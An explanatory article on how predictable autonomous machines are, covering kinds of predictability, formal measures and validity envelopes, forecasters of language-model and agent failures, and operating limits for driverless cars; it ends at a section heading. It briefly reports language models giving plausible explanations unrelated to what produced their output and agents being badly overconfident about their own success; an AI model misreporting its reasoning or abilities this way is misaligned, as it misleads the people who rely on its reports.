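# How predictable an autonomous machine is: judging its behaviour across situations and across everything it can do

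## What it means for a machine's behaviour to be predictable

An autonomous machine is a physical or software system that senses its surroundings and selects actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, some weapons, and software agents that write code or book travel over many steps. The people who build, deploy or are responsible for such a machine may not know what it will do next. Its behaviour is predictable to the extent that they can anticipate it, either in a particular case or across everything the machine might do.

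Autonomy and predictability both come in degrees. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the UN's disarmament research institute, define autonomy as a system's freedom and latitude in how it achieves its goals. They distinguish it from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action, and add that machines become more autonomous because people choose to make them so, not because they become more intelligent. Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, told delegates to the UN weapons talks that nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe a spectrum from mechanisms that barely adapt to machines so erratic that no military would field them, with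 little of practical interest at either end.

### A drone in a cave

Suppose a rescue team sends a small drone into an unmapped cave to look for two missing people. Rock blocks the radio signal after the first bend, so the drone has to find its own way.

A machine's situation is the set of conditions it meets at a given time. For a drone searching a cave, these might include its surroundings (a wet passage half a metre wide), its inputs (a camera image full of dust), its instructions (search, and come back with a fifth of the battery left) and other actors (a second drone, or a caver waving a torch).

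The drone's action space is the set of all actions, and sequences of actions, open to it, whether or not it has ever taken them. Hardware and software limit this set, and Blanchard and colleagues stress that a machine's unpredictability is therefore limited too. A drone without an arm cannot lift a rock, for example, though it can land on one, or on a person. Even a short list of actions can produce more sequences than any test programme will try. With ten choices at each step, ten steps allow ten billion different flights.

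Operating limits are the stated conditions for which the drone was designed and approved, such as dry passages at least a metre wide and flights of under twenty minutes. Engineers who work on road vehicles call this the operational design domain. The wet half-metre passage lies outside these limits, but the drone may still come to it. So a person can know well how the drone behaves at one fork, in good light and with a full battery, and still know little about its behaviour in the rest of the cave.

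### Technical, operational, and in its effects

In 2020 it was far from clear what people meant when they called an intelligent machine predictable. UNIDIR's press notice *Mystery Machines* (2020) gives this ambiguity as a reason for the study it announced, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020). The study distinguished three properties that had all been called predictability.

Technical predictability is how closely a machine's performance in use matches its performance in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the machine's individual actions on a mission. Predictability of effects is how well they can anticipate the results of using it, given both the machine and the setting.

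The drone can have high technical predictability and low operational predictability, or the reverse. Suppose it found nineteen out of twenty dummies in trial tunnels and goes on finding people at about that rate in real caves. Its technical predictability is high, but its operational predictability is low because the rescuers do not know there is a fork ahead, so they cannot tell whether the drone will turn left or right at it. If the drone instead follows a fixed route down a straight mine gallery, its operational predictability is high because everyone knows each move in advance. But if its heat camera, which worked well in dry test tunnels, misses half the people in the gallery's damp air, its technical predictability is poor.

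A drone's effects can be hard to predict even when it flies the same fixed route and its camera works exactly as it did in tests. The downwash from its rotors may or may not bring down a loose ceiling, depending on rock that no drone engineer has examined. Effects can also be easier to predict than the drone's actions. In a solid, empty cave, the order in which it visits the passages may be unpredictable, but it is nearly certain to produce a map.

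Operational predictability falls as the task and the environment become more complex and as more systems interact. Bode and Watts (2023) take this list from Holland Michel in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a study of uncrewed aircraft that hover over an area and then dive into a target. They also quote Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, for the view that predictability is less a property of the technology than of its interaction with the place where it works. For instance, the same drone with the same software is easy to anticipate in a mine gallery but hard to anticipate in a natural cavern. Predictability also depends on the observer, which is why Spazian and colleagues deny that it is a static or universally measurable quality. A pilot who has watched two hundred flights, for example, will predict the drone's next turn correctly more often than a newcomer.

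Calling a machine "highly predictable" is therefore unclear unless the speaker says which kind of predictability they mean, and in what setting. Test results are mostly evidence about technical predictability, because performance is the easiest thing to measure in a test. A rescue leader deciding whether to launch needs to know what effects the machine will have, and a good test score is only part of the evidence for that.

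### Surprises that are not errors

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system ..." The definition covers both correct and incorrect outcomes. Predictability depends on whether anyone could have foreseen an outcome at the time of deployment, not on whether the outcome follows logically from the way the system works.

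The drone might find the missing people by squeezing down a shaft that the team had taken for a dead end. The flight would still count as technically predictable, because the drone's job is to find people and it found them at its usual rate. By the measure of Taddeo and colleagues, the flight would be unpredictable even though it succeeded.

This success belongs among the problems because the rescuers had no way of knowing beforehand that the surprise would be a pleasant one. The next time a drone enters a shaft unexpectedly, it might drop gravel on somebody at the bottom. Taddeo and colleagues also warn that outcomes can be formally correct and still unwanted, even if designers and developers make no mistakes. Suppose the drone was instructed to cover as much passage as its battery allows. It finds an injured caver, logs the position and flies on, taking the only light with it. Because the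 drone followed its instruction, this outcome would not be counted as an error.

The broad definition groups a clever route with a crash, but a person deciding whether to use the drone will want to tell them apart. Holland Michel's categories let that person describe the result as foreseeable even though the route was not. The two approaches work well enough together if the question of Taddeo and colleagues comes first, to check that nobody has mistaken a low error rate for an ability to foresee the drone's behaviour.

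### Why a fixed program can still surprise its author

A machine without any randomness in it can still be unpredictable, though people often assume otherwise. Such a machine is deterministic: from the same starting state and with the same inputs, it will take the same actions every time. Whether somebody can predict those actions also depends on what they know about the machine and its surroundings. The drone's programmer knows every line of its program but has never seen the cave. A puddle that reflects the drone's lamp may trigger a rule written for another purpose, and the programmer will not expect what the drone does next, even though the program and its inputs fully determine it.

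A deeper obstacle is Rice's theorem, known since the 1950s, which establishes that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a particular output. An article on Mind Matters (2019) pairs it with Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to learn what some complex programs will do is to run them. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially a small one, but Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker that could certify any machine from its code alone.

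Randomness doesn't necessarily make a machine's behaviour much harder to predict. If the drone chooses at random between two equally safe passages, we can predict that it will get through safely, even though we can't predict which passage it will take.

### Reliability, and explanations that come too late

Reliability is how dependably a machine does its task. Engineers have long judged weapons and mechanical systems by it, but according to Wallach, people now also talk about predictability because reliability is no longer a sufficient standard for computers and robots that act increasingly on their own. A mediocre machine's failures can be easier to foresee than a reliable one's.

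*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes the subject as a research field of its own, describes six imaginary systems that drive cars on roads with varying amounts of fog and numbers of bends. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, but they differ in how easily their successes and failures can be predicted. One system's success depends almost wholly on how winding the road is, and a simple statistical curve forecasts it well. Another's depends in the same way on fog, and predicting two more requires knowing both conditions. The last two succeed and fail in patterns that only a much more complicated model could capture, if there is a pattern at all. An owner whose car fails on winding roads can keep it off them, but the owner of one of the last two cars has no such rule to follow.

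An average over all trips thus doesn't show where the failures occur, which is what a user most needs to know. Reliability still matters, because a drone that always crashes is perfectly predictable but useless.

Predicting a machine's behaviour is different from explaining it afterwards. When a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, the key question in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is whether people could have anticipated the failure, which an account of what went wrong does not answer. Explanations can also mislead, as when a language model, an AI system that generates text, produces a plausible, human-sounding reason that has little to do with what led to its output. Prediction can succeed without any explanation. Rescuers who notice that their drone turns back whenever the air is full of dust can plan around the habit without knowing its cause. A sound explanation of one crash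 may help to forecast the next, so investigators have good reason to look for it, but it gives no assurance to someone who must decide today whether to rely on the machine.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

The most familiar source of unpredictability is a change of conditions. Spazian and colleagues list differences between development data and deployment data among the most common faults in autonomous systems, and the heat camera in damp air is a small example. Watching the machine for longer only partly solves the problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* proves that past behaviour only partly determines what an agent will do in a new environment, even if the agent is competent and always makes the best choice by its own judgement. This is because agents with different internal pictures of the world can behave identically so far and differently later. Past behaviour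 does usefully narrow the range of what the agent might do.

A system that learns from data is harder to predict than one that follows rules written by a programmer, because nobody wrote down the patterns it learned. Cummings (2026) reports that the vast majority of AI in weapons systems is still rules-based, though militaries are making significant efforts to add neural networks and agents.

Some machines have built-in randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. This makes their reliability hard to gauge, as Modern War Institute's *Laplace's Demon and the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* notes about AI decision tools.

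Small differences can grow over a long chain of actions. A drone that drifts ten centimetres to the left at the first fork may enter a different passage from the one forecast, and the forecast then covers none of the situations it meets afterwards.

Machines can also react to one another. Spazian and colleagues describe hidden interactions, within and between systems, that can set up feedback loops none of the designers intended.

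Finally, a machine may change after its release. Wallach points out that fixing a fault or adding a feature can alter its behaviour in ways that only another round of extensive testing would reveal, and he considers it impossible to retest a system that learns all the time. Holland Michel has the same worry about machines that adjust themselves during a mission, since they may acquire behaviours that no test has covered.

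These sources add up, and no one expects to remove them all. In a later UNIDIR report on data problems in military systems, Holland Michel described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That description is probably too strong for a drone on a fixed route down a mine gallery, but about right for one in an unmapped cave.

### How much unpredictability is too much

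How much unpredictability is acceptable depends on how much harm the machine can do. Risk analysts often multiply the probability of a bad event by its consequences, and Wallach uses this rule to compare an autonomous machine gun with an autonomous system that can launch a ballistic missile. The same small chance of odd behaviour is a much greater risk in the missile system. Blanchard and colleagues infer that a highly unpredictable machine with a negligible impact might be acceptable under certain conditions. Taddeo and colleagues argue that the higher the impact of the decisions a system supports, the less risk anyone should accept.

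Unpredictable behaviour is more dangerous when a machine acts quickly. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) observe that developers find it hard to plan for every operational case and that short decision times increase the danger of failure. A supervisor who needs five seconds to understand what a machine is doing cannot prevent an action that takes half a second. One malfunction can also lead to another, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that in a weapon, such a chain reaction may cause several unintended attacks before anyone intervenes.

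Unlike a human driver's bad habit, a flaw in a program is present in every machine that runs it. If an odd manoeuvre occurs in one flight out of a million, a single rescue team will almost certainly never see it, but a fleet of ten thousand drones, each flying ten times a day, will produce it about once every ten days. If a particular kind of situation triggers the manoeuvre, many drones may do it at once. When the effect is irreversible, as with a death or the start of hostilities, learning from the first occurrence cannot help the people it harmed.

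Full predictability is still not a sensible goal. To predict the drone's every move, the rescuers would already have to know the cave, and they would then have little reason to send the drone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a marketing speech that a language model writes from an outline. The client wants to be surprised by the wording but wants to know in advance that the speech will keep to the outline, offend nobody and persuade the audience.

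An essay on HackerNoon gives a short proof that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof applies only to exact prediction of decisions. People may still be able to forecast where those decisions will lead, just as a weak chess player who cannot predict a champion's next move can still say with great confidence who will win.

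Similarly, the rescuers need good reason to believe that the drone will keep its rotors away from people, leave loose rock alone and turn back while it still has enough charge to get out, but they don't need to know which passage it will take at the third fork.

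## Stating what must be predicted, by whom and how accurately

A rescue leader who asks whether the cave drone is predictable has to say what she wants predicted. She could ask for a forecast of every turn, a forecast of the flight's result, or only an assurance that the drone will not do certain things, such as fly into a person. Each request needs different evidence, and a drone that meets one may not meet the others. She also has to decide who will make the forecast and how much error she will accept.

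### Actions, outcomes and harms

The designer of a simple machine can usually picture everything it will do. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a toaster, whose designer pictures the bread and how the heating element will affect it. A cloth put in the toaster may catch fire, because the designer never pictured a cloth there.

The IBM engineers who built Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could not list a good reply to every position, because chess has far too many. If they had programmed in their own preferred moves, it would have played no better than they did, and none of them was a world champion. Deep Blue therefore worked out for itself where each move might lead. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict its answer to, say, an attack on its king, but they could still, as Bostrom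 and Yudkowsky explain, be justifiably confident that its moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. They could not be certain of winning any particular game, and Deep Blue won two of the match's six games, lost one and drew three.

Conversely, a machine's output can be easy to predict even when its errors are not. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions a program that sorts items into categories and gives every item the same label. Anyone can predict its next label, but to predict when that label will be wrong, they would have to sort the items correctly themselves. A drone that reported "nobody here" from every passage would be just as easy to predict, but rescuers still wouldn't know which reports to disbelieve.

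The harms that matter need to be stated separately from success at the task. This is easy to overlook in chess, because Deep Blue could only output legal moves, and its programmers knew without a forecast that it would not injure Kasparov. But a drone can find a missing caver and bring gravel down on him in the same flight, and a forecast that it will find him does not cover the falling gravel.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that when a machine works across many fields, on problems its engineers never foresaw, designers will have to specify good behaviour by its consequences. They admit this sounds odd, like an engineer who has no idea whether his aeroplane will flap its wings or fill itself with helium, but assures everybody that it is very safe. Yet they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a machine this general. In their view, the difficulty is telling a trustworthy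 assurance from wishful thinking, which requires checking what the machine is trying to do. A rescue team has an easier way to prevent some harms from its drone, since a cage around the rotors prevents cuts whatever the drone is trying to do.

Forecasts of single actions are worth making where people have to fit their own movements around the machine's, as workers beside a robot arm do. But a traveller whose software agent books a flight wants the right ticket and wants to be sure that the agent won't overspend or send her passport number to a stranger. She doesn't care what order it searches the airlines in.

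### Predicting a more intelligent machine

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a machine more intelligent than they are, even if they know its final goals. His proof, which also appears in HackerNoon's essay, is that anyone who could predict a superintelligence's decisions would have to be just as intelligent.

Predicting a decision does not require being as intelligent as the decider, which weakens Yampolskiy's proof. Suppose a child has a second copy of a deterministic chess program. By running the copy on the same position, she can learn the program's next move without getting any better at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy made the prediction, but that doesn't matter to somebody who only needs a forecast. (A copy would be of little use for the drone, because nobody can feed it the inputs from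 an unmapped cave.) The proof also leaves out time, although a weaker player may find in a week the move that a champion finds in a second. And even a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal. At most, then, the proof establishes that an unaided person will fail to predict some decisions of a more intelligent machine.

A machine can surprise people without being more intelligent than they are. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital, a reference website on AI safety, to make the point that a less competent machine may search among options that people have trouble handling.

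His own paper allows for other kinds of forecast. He accepts that statistical prediction can beat guesswork, and he cites the idea that as a program becomes more intelligent, observers should grow less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the final outcome. He also collects replies from people who think much remains predictable. Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligent agents to follow economic rationality in some respects. Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities, and Arbital's contributors add that no agent, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some physical processes with no shortcut for predicting their details become predictable when described more coarsely, which makes Wolfram's computational irreducibility somewhat less of an obstacle to prediction.

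One of Yampolskiy's worries still holds. He writes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable result, and that the great majority of them are unsafe or otherwise undesirable. Someone who can predict the result a machine will reach may therefore still not know what harm it will do on the way. He concludes from AI's unpredictability that completely safe AI will never be possible. That doesn't follow from unpredictable actions alone, since nobody could predict Deep Blue's moves, yet none of them could hurt anyone. The conclusion is more plausible for a machine with wide access to the world, because nobody can list all the harmful actions it could take.

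### Unpredictability as a number

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* offers a formula that forces its user to name the target, the forecaster and the accuracy. The target is "validity", a measurable indicator of how good a result is, such as whether an answer is correct or a journey safe. For a machine that carries no memory from one job to the next, and with the notation slightly simplified, unpredictability is

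$$Q(p, D, F_b) = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,S\big(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big)\,\big]$$

Here $i$ is the instance, one job such as a single journey, $s$ is the system that does it and $u$ is the user. $D$ is the mix of jobs, systems and users, each as frequent as it will be in practice. $V$ is the validity of the result before it is known, and $v$ is the value it takes, for instance 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. $p$ gives the true probabilities of those values. The predictor $\hat p$ takes $i$, $s$ and $u$ and returns its own probabilities for $V$. The vertical bar means "given".

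The scoring rule $S$ turns the gap between the forecast and the result into a penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that penalty over everything in $D$ and over the randomness in the results. $F_b$ is the family of predictors that somebody can build within a budget $b$ of computing power, memory, time, data or adjustable parameters. The $\min$ is taken over that family, so $Q$ is the lowest average penalty that any of its predictors achieves. A high $Q$ means that even the best predictor within the budget will often be badly wrong.

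The full version adds time by replacing $V$ with $V_{t+h}$, the validity $h$ steps after the present time $t$. It also gives the predictor $H_{\le t}$, the history so far of jobs, systems, users, outputs and results. The prediction horizon, $h$, is about zero when somebody asks whether a chatbot will answer the present question correctly, and long when a company asks how well a model it has not yet trained will do. For the rescue team, predicting tonight's flight is a separate problem from predicting next winter's flights, which will have new software and a new pilot, and success at one is weak evidence about the other.

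Because $F_b$ is part of the definition, a machine's unpredictability can fall while the machine stays the same. Failures that look random may turn out to have a pattern once someone puts in more effort or collects better data. If the machine and its surroundings were deterministic and the budget were unlimited, $Q$ would be zero, though finding the perfect predictor would usually be infeasible.

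### Two cars with the same success rate

A common choice for $S$ is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result. Lower scores are better, and the score rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21, while one who claims to be certain of it averages 0.3. When the remaining uncertainty is pure chance, no forecaster can average better than 0.21.

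Two self-driving cars, simplified from the six in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, each complete 62.5% of their journeys, or five in every eight. One of them fails on every winding road and nowhere else, and winding roads make up three journeys in eight. The other's failures follow no pattern that anyone can see. A forecaster who knows only the average says 62.5% every time. For either car, the average Brier score is then

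$$0.625 \times (1 - 0.625)^2 + 0.375 \times (0 - 0.625)^2 \approx 0.234$$

Suppose the forecaster now knows what type of road is coming. For the car that fails on winding roads, she forecasts a 100% chance of success before a straight road and 0% before a winding one, and her score drops to zero. The patternless car succeeds on five journeys in eight on either type of road, so her best forecast is still 62.5% and her score is still 0.234. She might lower that score if she discovered, for example, that the car fails when the sun is low.

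A car that failed on every journey would also score zero, since the forecaster could give it a 0% chance of success each time, but it would be as useless as the drone that always crashes. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends balancing predictability against performance, although it also urges people to put predictability first, which nobody can do literally. The balance sometimes favours the weaker machine. In a contest between AI agents on navigation tasks, Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and the paper suggests that a user might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

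Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) give the example of two driving systems in *PredictaBoard*, a test of how well outside predictors foresee language models' errors. One always detects pedestrians by day but has a predictably high failure rate at night. The other does better on average but fails at random. The researchers judge the first safer because a human can take over at dusk. But if the owner lets it drive at night anyway, the second is safer.

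### The validity envelope

The pedestrian example suggests how to use a machine that is only partly good: find the conditions in which it can be trusted and stay inside them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls this region the validity envelope and defines it as the largest part $D'$ of the mix $D$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{D'}[V] \ge \omega \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{D'}\big[S(\hat p, v)\big] \le \sigma$$

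The subscript means that both averages cover only the cases inside $D'$. The threshold $\omega$ (omega) is the lowest average validity the user will accept, and $\sigma$ (sigma) is the highest average forecasting penalty the user will accept.

The limit on the penalty stops people from choosing the envelope with hindsight. Without it, anyone could pick out the journeys on which the patternless car succeeded and call them a set with perfect validity. The forecast for each of those journeys was 62.5%, which gives a penalty of about 0.14, so the set does not qualify when $\sigma$ is 0.05. No other set qualifies either, so the patternless car has no envelope.

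For the car that fails on winding roads, the envelope should contain only straight roads, and it does when $\omega$ is 100%. Lower thresholds can let in winding roads too. If 500 of 800 journeys are on straight roads and the user asks for 95%, the largest qualifying set contains all 500 plus 26 winding journeys on which the car is certain to fail, because 500 successes in 526 is just over 95%. A cautious user should apply the thresholds to each recognisable type of journey as well as to the whole set.

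The stakes determine where to set the threshold $\omega$. If a successful flight gains $g$ and a failed one loses $c$, launching is worthwhile on average only when the chance of success is above $c/(c+g)$. If a failure loses nineteen times what a success gains, the threshold is 95%. The rescue leader could then require that, before each launch, a predictor with the cave survey and the battery reading state the chance that the drone will come back within twenty minutes without touching anyone. The team would launch only if the stated chance was at least 95%, and the average Brier score over the trial flights launched under this rule would have to be at most 0.05. If the true chance of success is 95% on every flight, a forecaster who always states 95% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475, just under the limit. Operating limits, such as those for road vehicles, are a written and approved approximation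 to such an envelope.

### People and machines as forecasters

The person using the machine is the obvious one to predict its behaviour, but the evidence, mostly about language models, suggests that users do this poorly. Pacchiardi and colleagues review studies in which people were only marginally better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly, and in which people who had seen a model do well then expected too much of it. One reason may be that a model can solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one of the same type, which people seldom do.

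According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, how hard people find a question is a good guide to whether a language model will get it right, but people use this guide poorly when they look for errors. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 participants forecast how strongly a chatbot's instructions would bring out various traits. Their forecasts of empathy correlated well, at 0.68, with a measurement taken inside the model, but the levels they forecast were systematically wrong. People seem better at ranking cases than at estimating how likely each one is.

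A machine's predictions of its own success are easy to get but can be too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every language model they tested was overconfident about its own success, although most predicted it better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that one agent's forecasts of its success averaged 77%, although it succeeded 22% of the time.

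How well a language model predicts its own failures depends partly on what it is asked to estimate. In *Beyond Confidence*, Wang (2026) asked twelve language models for several self-assessments besides confidence. Their estimates of the effort a task needed were less over-optimistic than their confidence, and predicted failure best on tasks that required a lot of reasoning. Confidence was the better predictor on tasks that mainly required retrieving facts.

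There is also reason to doubt that a model can predict its own correctness better than an outside predictor can. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a predictor trained on the records of many language models beat models trained to predict only their own correctness, and it beat the stated confidence of much larger models. However, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports an older result for four versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in which the model's own confidence had slightly better Brier scores than an outside predictor, for instance 0.096 against 0.125 for the largest version. The same paper notes that later training on human preferences has been found to make such confidence estimates worse. The outside predictor could also make its forecasts without running GPT-3. By withholding tasks to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success, users could avoid 46% of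 the failures and lose only 1.5% of the correct answers.

### How well outside models forecast single tasks

Researchers usually grade these predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen task the machine got right than to a randomly chosen task it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are accurate, so a user with a 95% rule also needs the Brier score or a calibration check.

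In early work, Pacchiardi and colleagues combined 41 language models with twelve simple predictors based on each question's text. Most of the predictors were barely better than guessing, and the best scored near 0.7. The share of questions a user could safely accept fell sharply when the permitted error rate dropped from 20% to 10%.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, did better by describing what each question demands. They wrote scales for eighteen demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions on them. A machine gets a profile of its abilities on the same scales. Suppose its abilities on four of them are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is failure, because the question requires level 4 on the second scale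 and the machine reaches only 2.

A statistical model using these ratings forecast the success of fifteen language models with an average AUROC of 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new kinds of task and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Forecasts based only on each model's average accuracy would score 0.5, because they would give every question the same chance of success. On the new benchmarks, a predictor that used only the wording of the questions scored 0.48, worse than guessing. Forecasts based on the demand scales lost the most accuracy on models built for long reasoning, and none of the fifteen models is newer than early 2025.

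Language models that answer one question are simpler than agents that work through many steps. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, studied agents that write and repair software, using a method that examiners developed for school tests. Each agent has an ability $\theta$ (theta), each task has a difficulty $\beta$ (beta), and the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

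where $e$ is the constant 2.718. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is two units above it has about 88%. Ge and colleagues split ability into a part for the language model and a part for its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and instructions. They estimated the difficulty of untried tasks from the task description, the existing code, the tests and a model solution.

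For new tasks from a benchmark that already had other results, the predictors' AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for predictions based on each agent's average success rate. For two entirely new benchmarks, the predictors scored between 0.67 and 0.74, while a version that had seen all the answers scored 0.91. The researchers call these forecasts a coarse first estimate. The method cannot handle a language model or scaffold missing from its data, which is a serious gap for anyone judging a new product. The difficulty number may also reflect things such as strict grading or how familiar a task is, as *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out.

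A predictor of an agent's failures can have a high AUROC even if it uses no information about an attempt except which task it was. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that the same agent tried ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 10% or 90%, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty attempts. Within either task its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same prediction.

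Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared good and bad attempts at the same task across several large collections of agent runs. Early in a run, predictors based on the agent's behaviour scored between about 0.50 and 0.55, and readings from inside the language model helped little. Scores rose later in the run in some collections, reaching 0.65 after twenty turns in one. Stopping doubtful runs early saved resources only when predictors scored at least about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to spend computing time on worked better than stopping runs early.

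An outside model may help the rescue leader decide which caves to send the drone into, but be little help in deciding whether to call it back after the first bend. A drone's first minute could be more informative than a software agent's first few steps, though. To find out, the team would have to compare good and bad flights in the same cave.

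## Marking out the situations in which the machine may operate

A rescue team that compares its drone's flights in one cave learns mostly about that cave. Before sending the drone anywhere else, the team has to decide which caves are similar enough for the results to apply, and write that decision down as operating limits. Much of the published evidence on how such limits work comes from driverless cars, because companies run them on public roads and have to report some of what goes wrong.

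### What the limits contain

The US Department of Transportation introduced the term "operational design domain" in a 2016 policy. Under that policy, a developer should state the speeds, road types, geographical area and environmental conditions for which it designed an automated vehicle.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the US transport safety board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, gives the short list of limits Uber set for the cars it was testing there in 2018. The cars were allowed to drive themselves at up to 45 miles per hour, on urban and rural roads but not highways, in most weather but not heavy rain or snow, and on wet or dry surfaces but not snow-covered ones. Uber set no limit on lighting conditions, so the cars also drove at night. They had to keep to routes that Uber had mapped by driving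 a car along them with its sensors recording.

The software enforced only part of this list. The operator in the driver's seat could not switch on automated driving away from a mapped route, but she had to notice bad weather herself. A limit has no effect unless a person or a sensor checks it while the machine is operating, so its author should choose terms that the person or sensor can check. "Visibility under 150 metres" leaves much less room for argument than "heavy rain". A laser on the cave drone can measure whether a passage is a metre wide, but no sensor on board can detect whether the roof is about to fall.

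Traffic and temporary conditions are harder to write down, because a map made in March won't show roadworks that begin in April, a burst water main or a police cordon. Sometimes a person can alert the cars to a change. California adopted rules in April 2026 that let emergency officials send a company an electronic request to have its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. When nobody alerts the car, it has to detect the change itself.

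Developers also revise the limits after bad experiences. In May 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive onto flooded roads. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA.

### How quickly the combinations multiply

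Suppose a developer describes each situation by ten conditions, such as rain, light, speed and the number of pedestrians, and allows each condition five values. The number of different situations is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

Ten conditions with five possible values each can combine in almost 9.8 million ways. Testing every combination for one minute, without a break, would take more than 18 years, and an eleventh condition would raise that to about 93 years. Real conditions have far more than five values, and their order matters too, since a car that has just driven from bright sunshine into fog is in a different situation from one that has been in fog for an hour.

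Engineers therefore leave out impossible combinations, give more tests to common ones, and choose tests that cover several things at once. One method is to include every pair of values in at least one test. The ten conditions have 1,125 such pairs, but each test contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. This works well when two conditions are enough to cause a failure. When a failure needs a particular combination of four, forty tests can include at most forty of the 625 possible combinations of those conditions, or about 6%.

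A simulator can run many more tests than a car on a road, but it contains only what somebody thought to model. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) warns that machines may behave unexpectedly when their developers move them from a virtual environment into the physical world. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on a physical rig revealed the limitations of the hardware.

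### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Some dangerous situations arise even when every part of the car works as designed, such as when a camera mistakes the low sun for a headlamp. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this "safety of the intended functionality", while a separate car industry standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 sorts situations into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the machine's behaviour in them is hazardous. For the cave drone, the four areas might contain the following.

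| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Dry, wide passages, where the drone has flown many times | Damp air, in which the team has seen the heat camera miss people |
| **Unknown** | Passages with crystal walls, which nobody has tried but which would cause no trouble | Passages full of bats, which nobody has thought about and which would fly into the rotors |

Developers deal with a known unsafe situation by changing the machine or by excluding the situation from its operating limits. Once the rescue team knows about the bats, for example, it can put a cage around the drone's rotors or keep the drone out of caves with bats in them. Either way, developers then have to test whether the change works. To find unknown unsafe situations, they drive long distances, vary simulated scenes at random, study other people's accidents and ask experts what could go wrong. The standard allows some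 unknown unsafe situations to remain, but the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

Nobody can directly measure the area of unnoticed hazards, because developers can count only the hazards they have found. Suppose a test fleet finds forty new hazards in its first million kilometres, ten in its second and two in its third. There may be few hazards left, or the fleet may only have found all it can on those particular roads. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash on it.

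The area can also grow after testing ends. For example, a new kind of electric scooter may become popular, or a software update may make the car behave unsafely where it used to be safe.

### A person outside a crossing in Tempe

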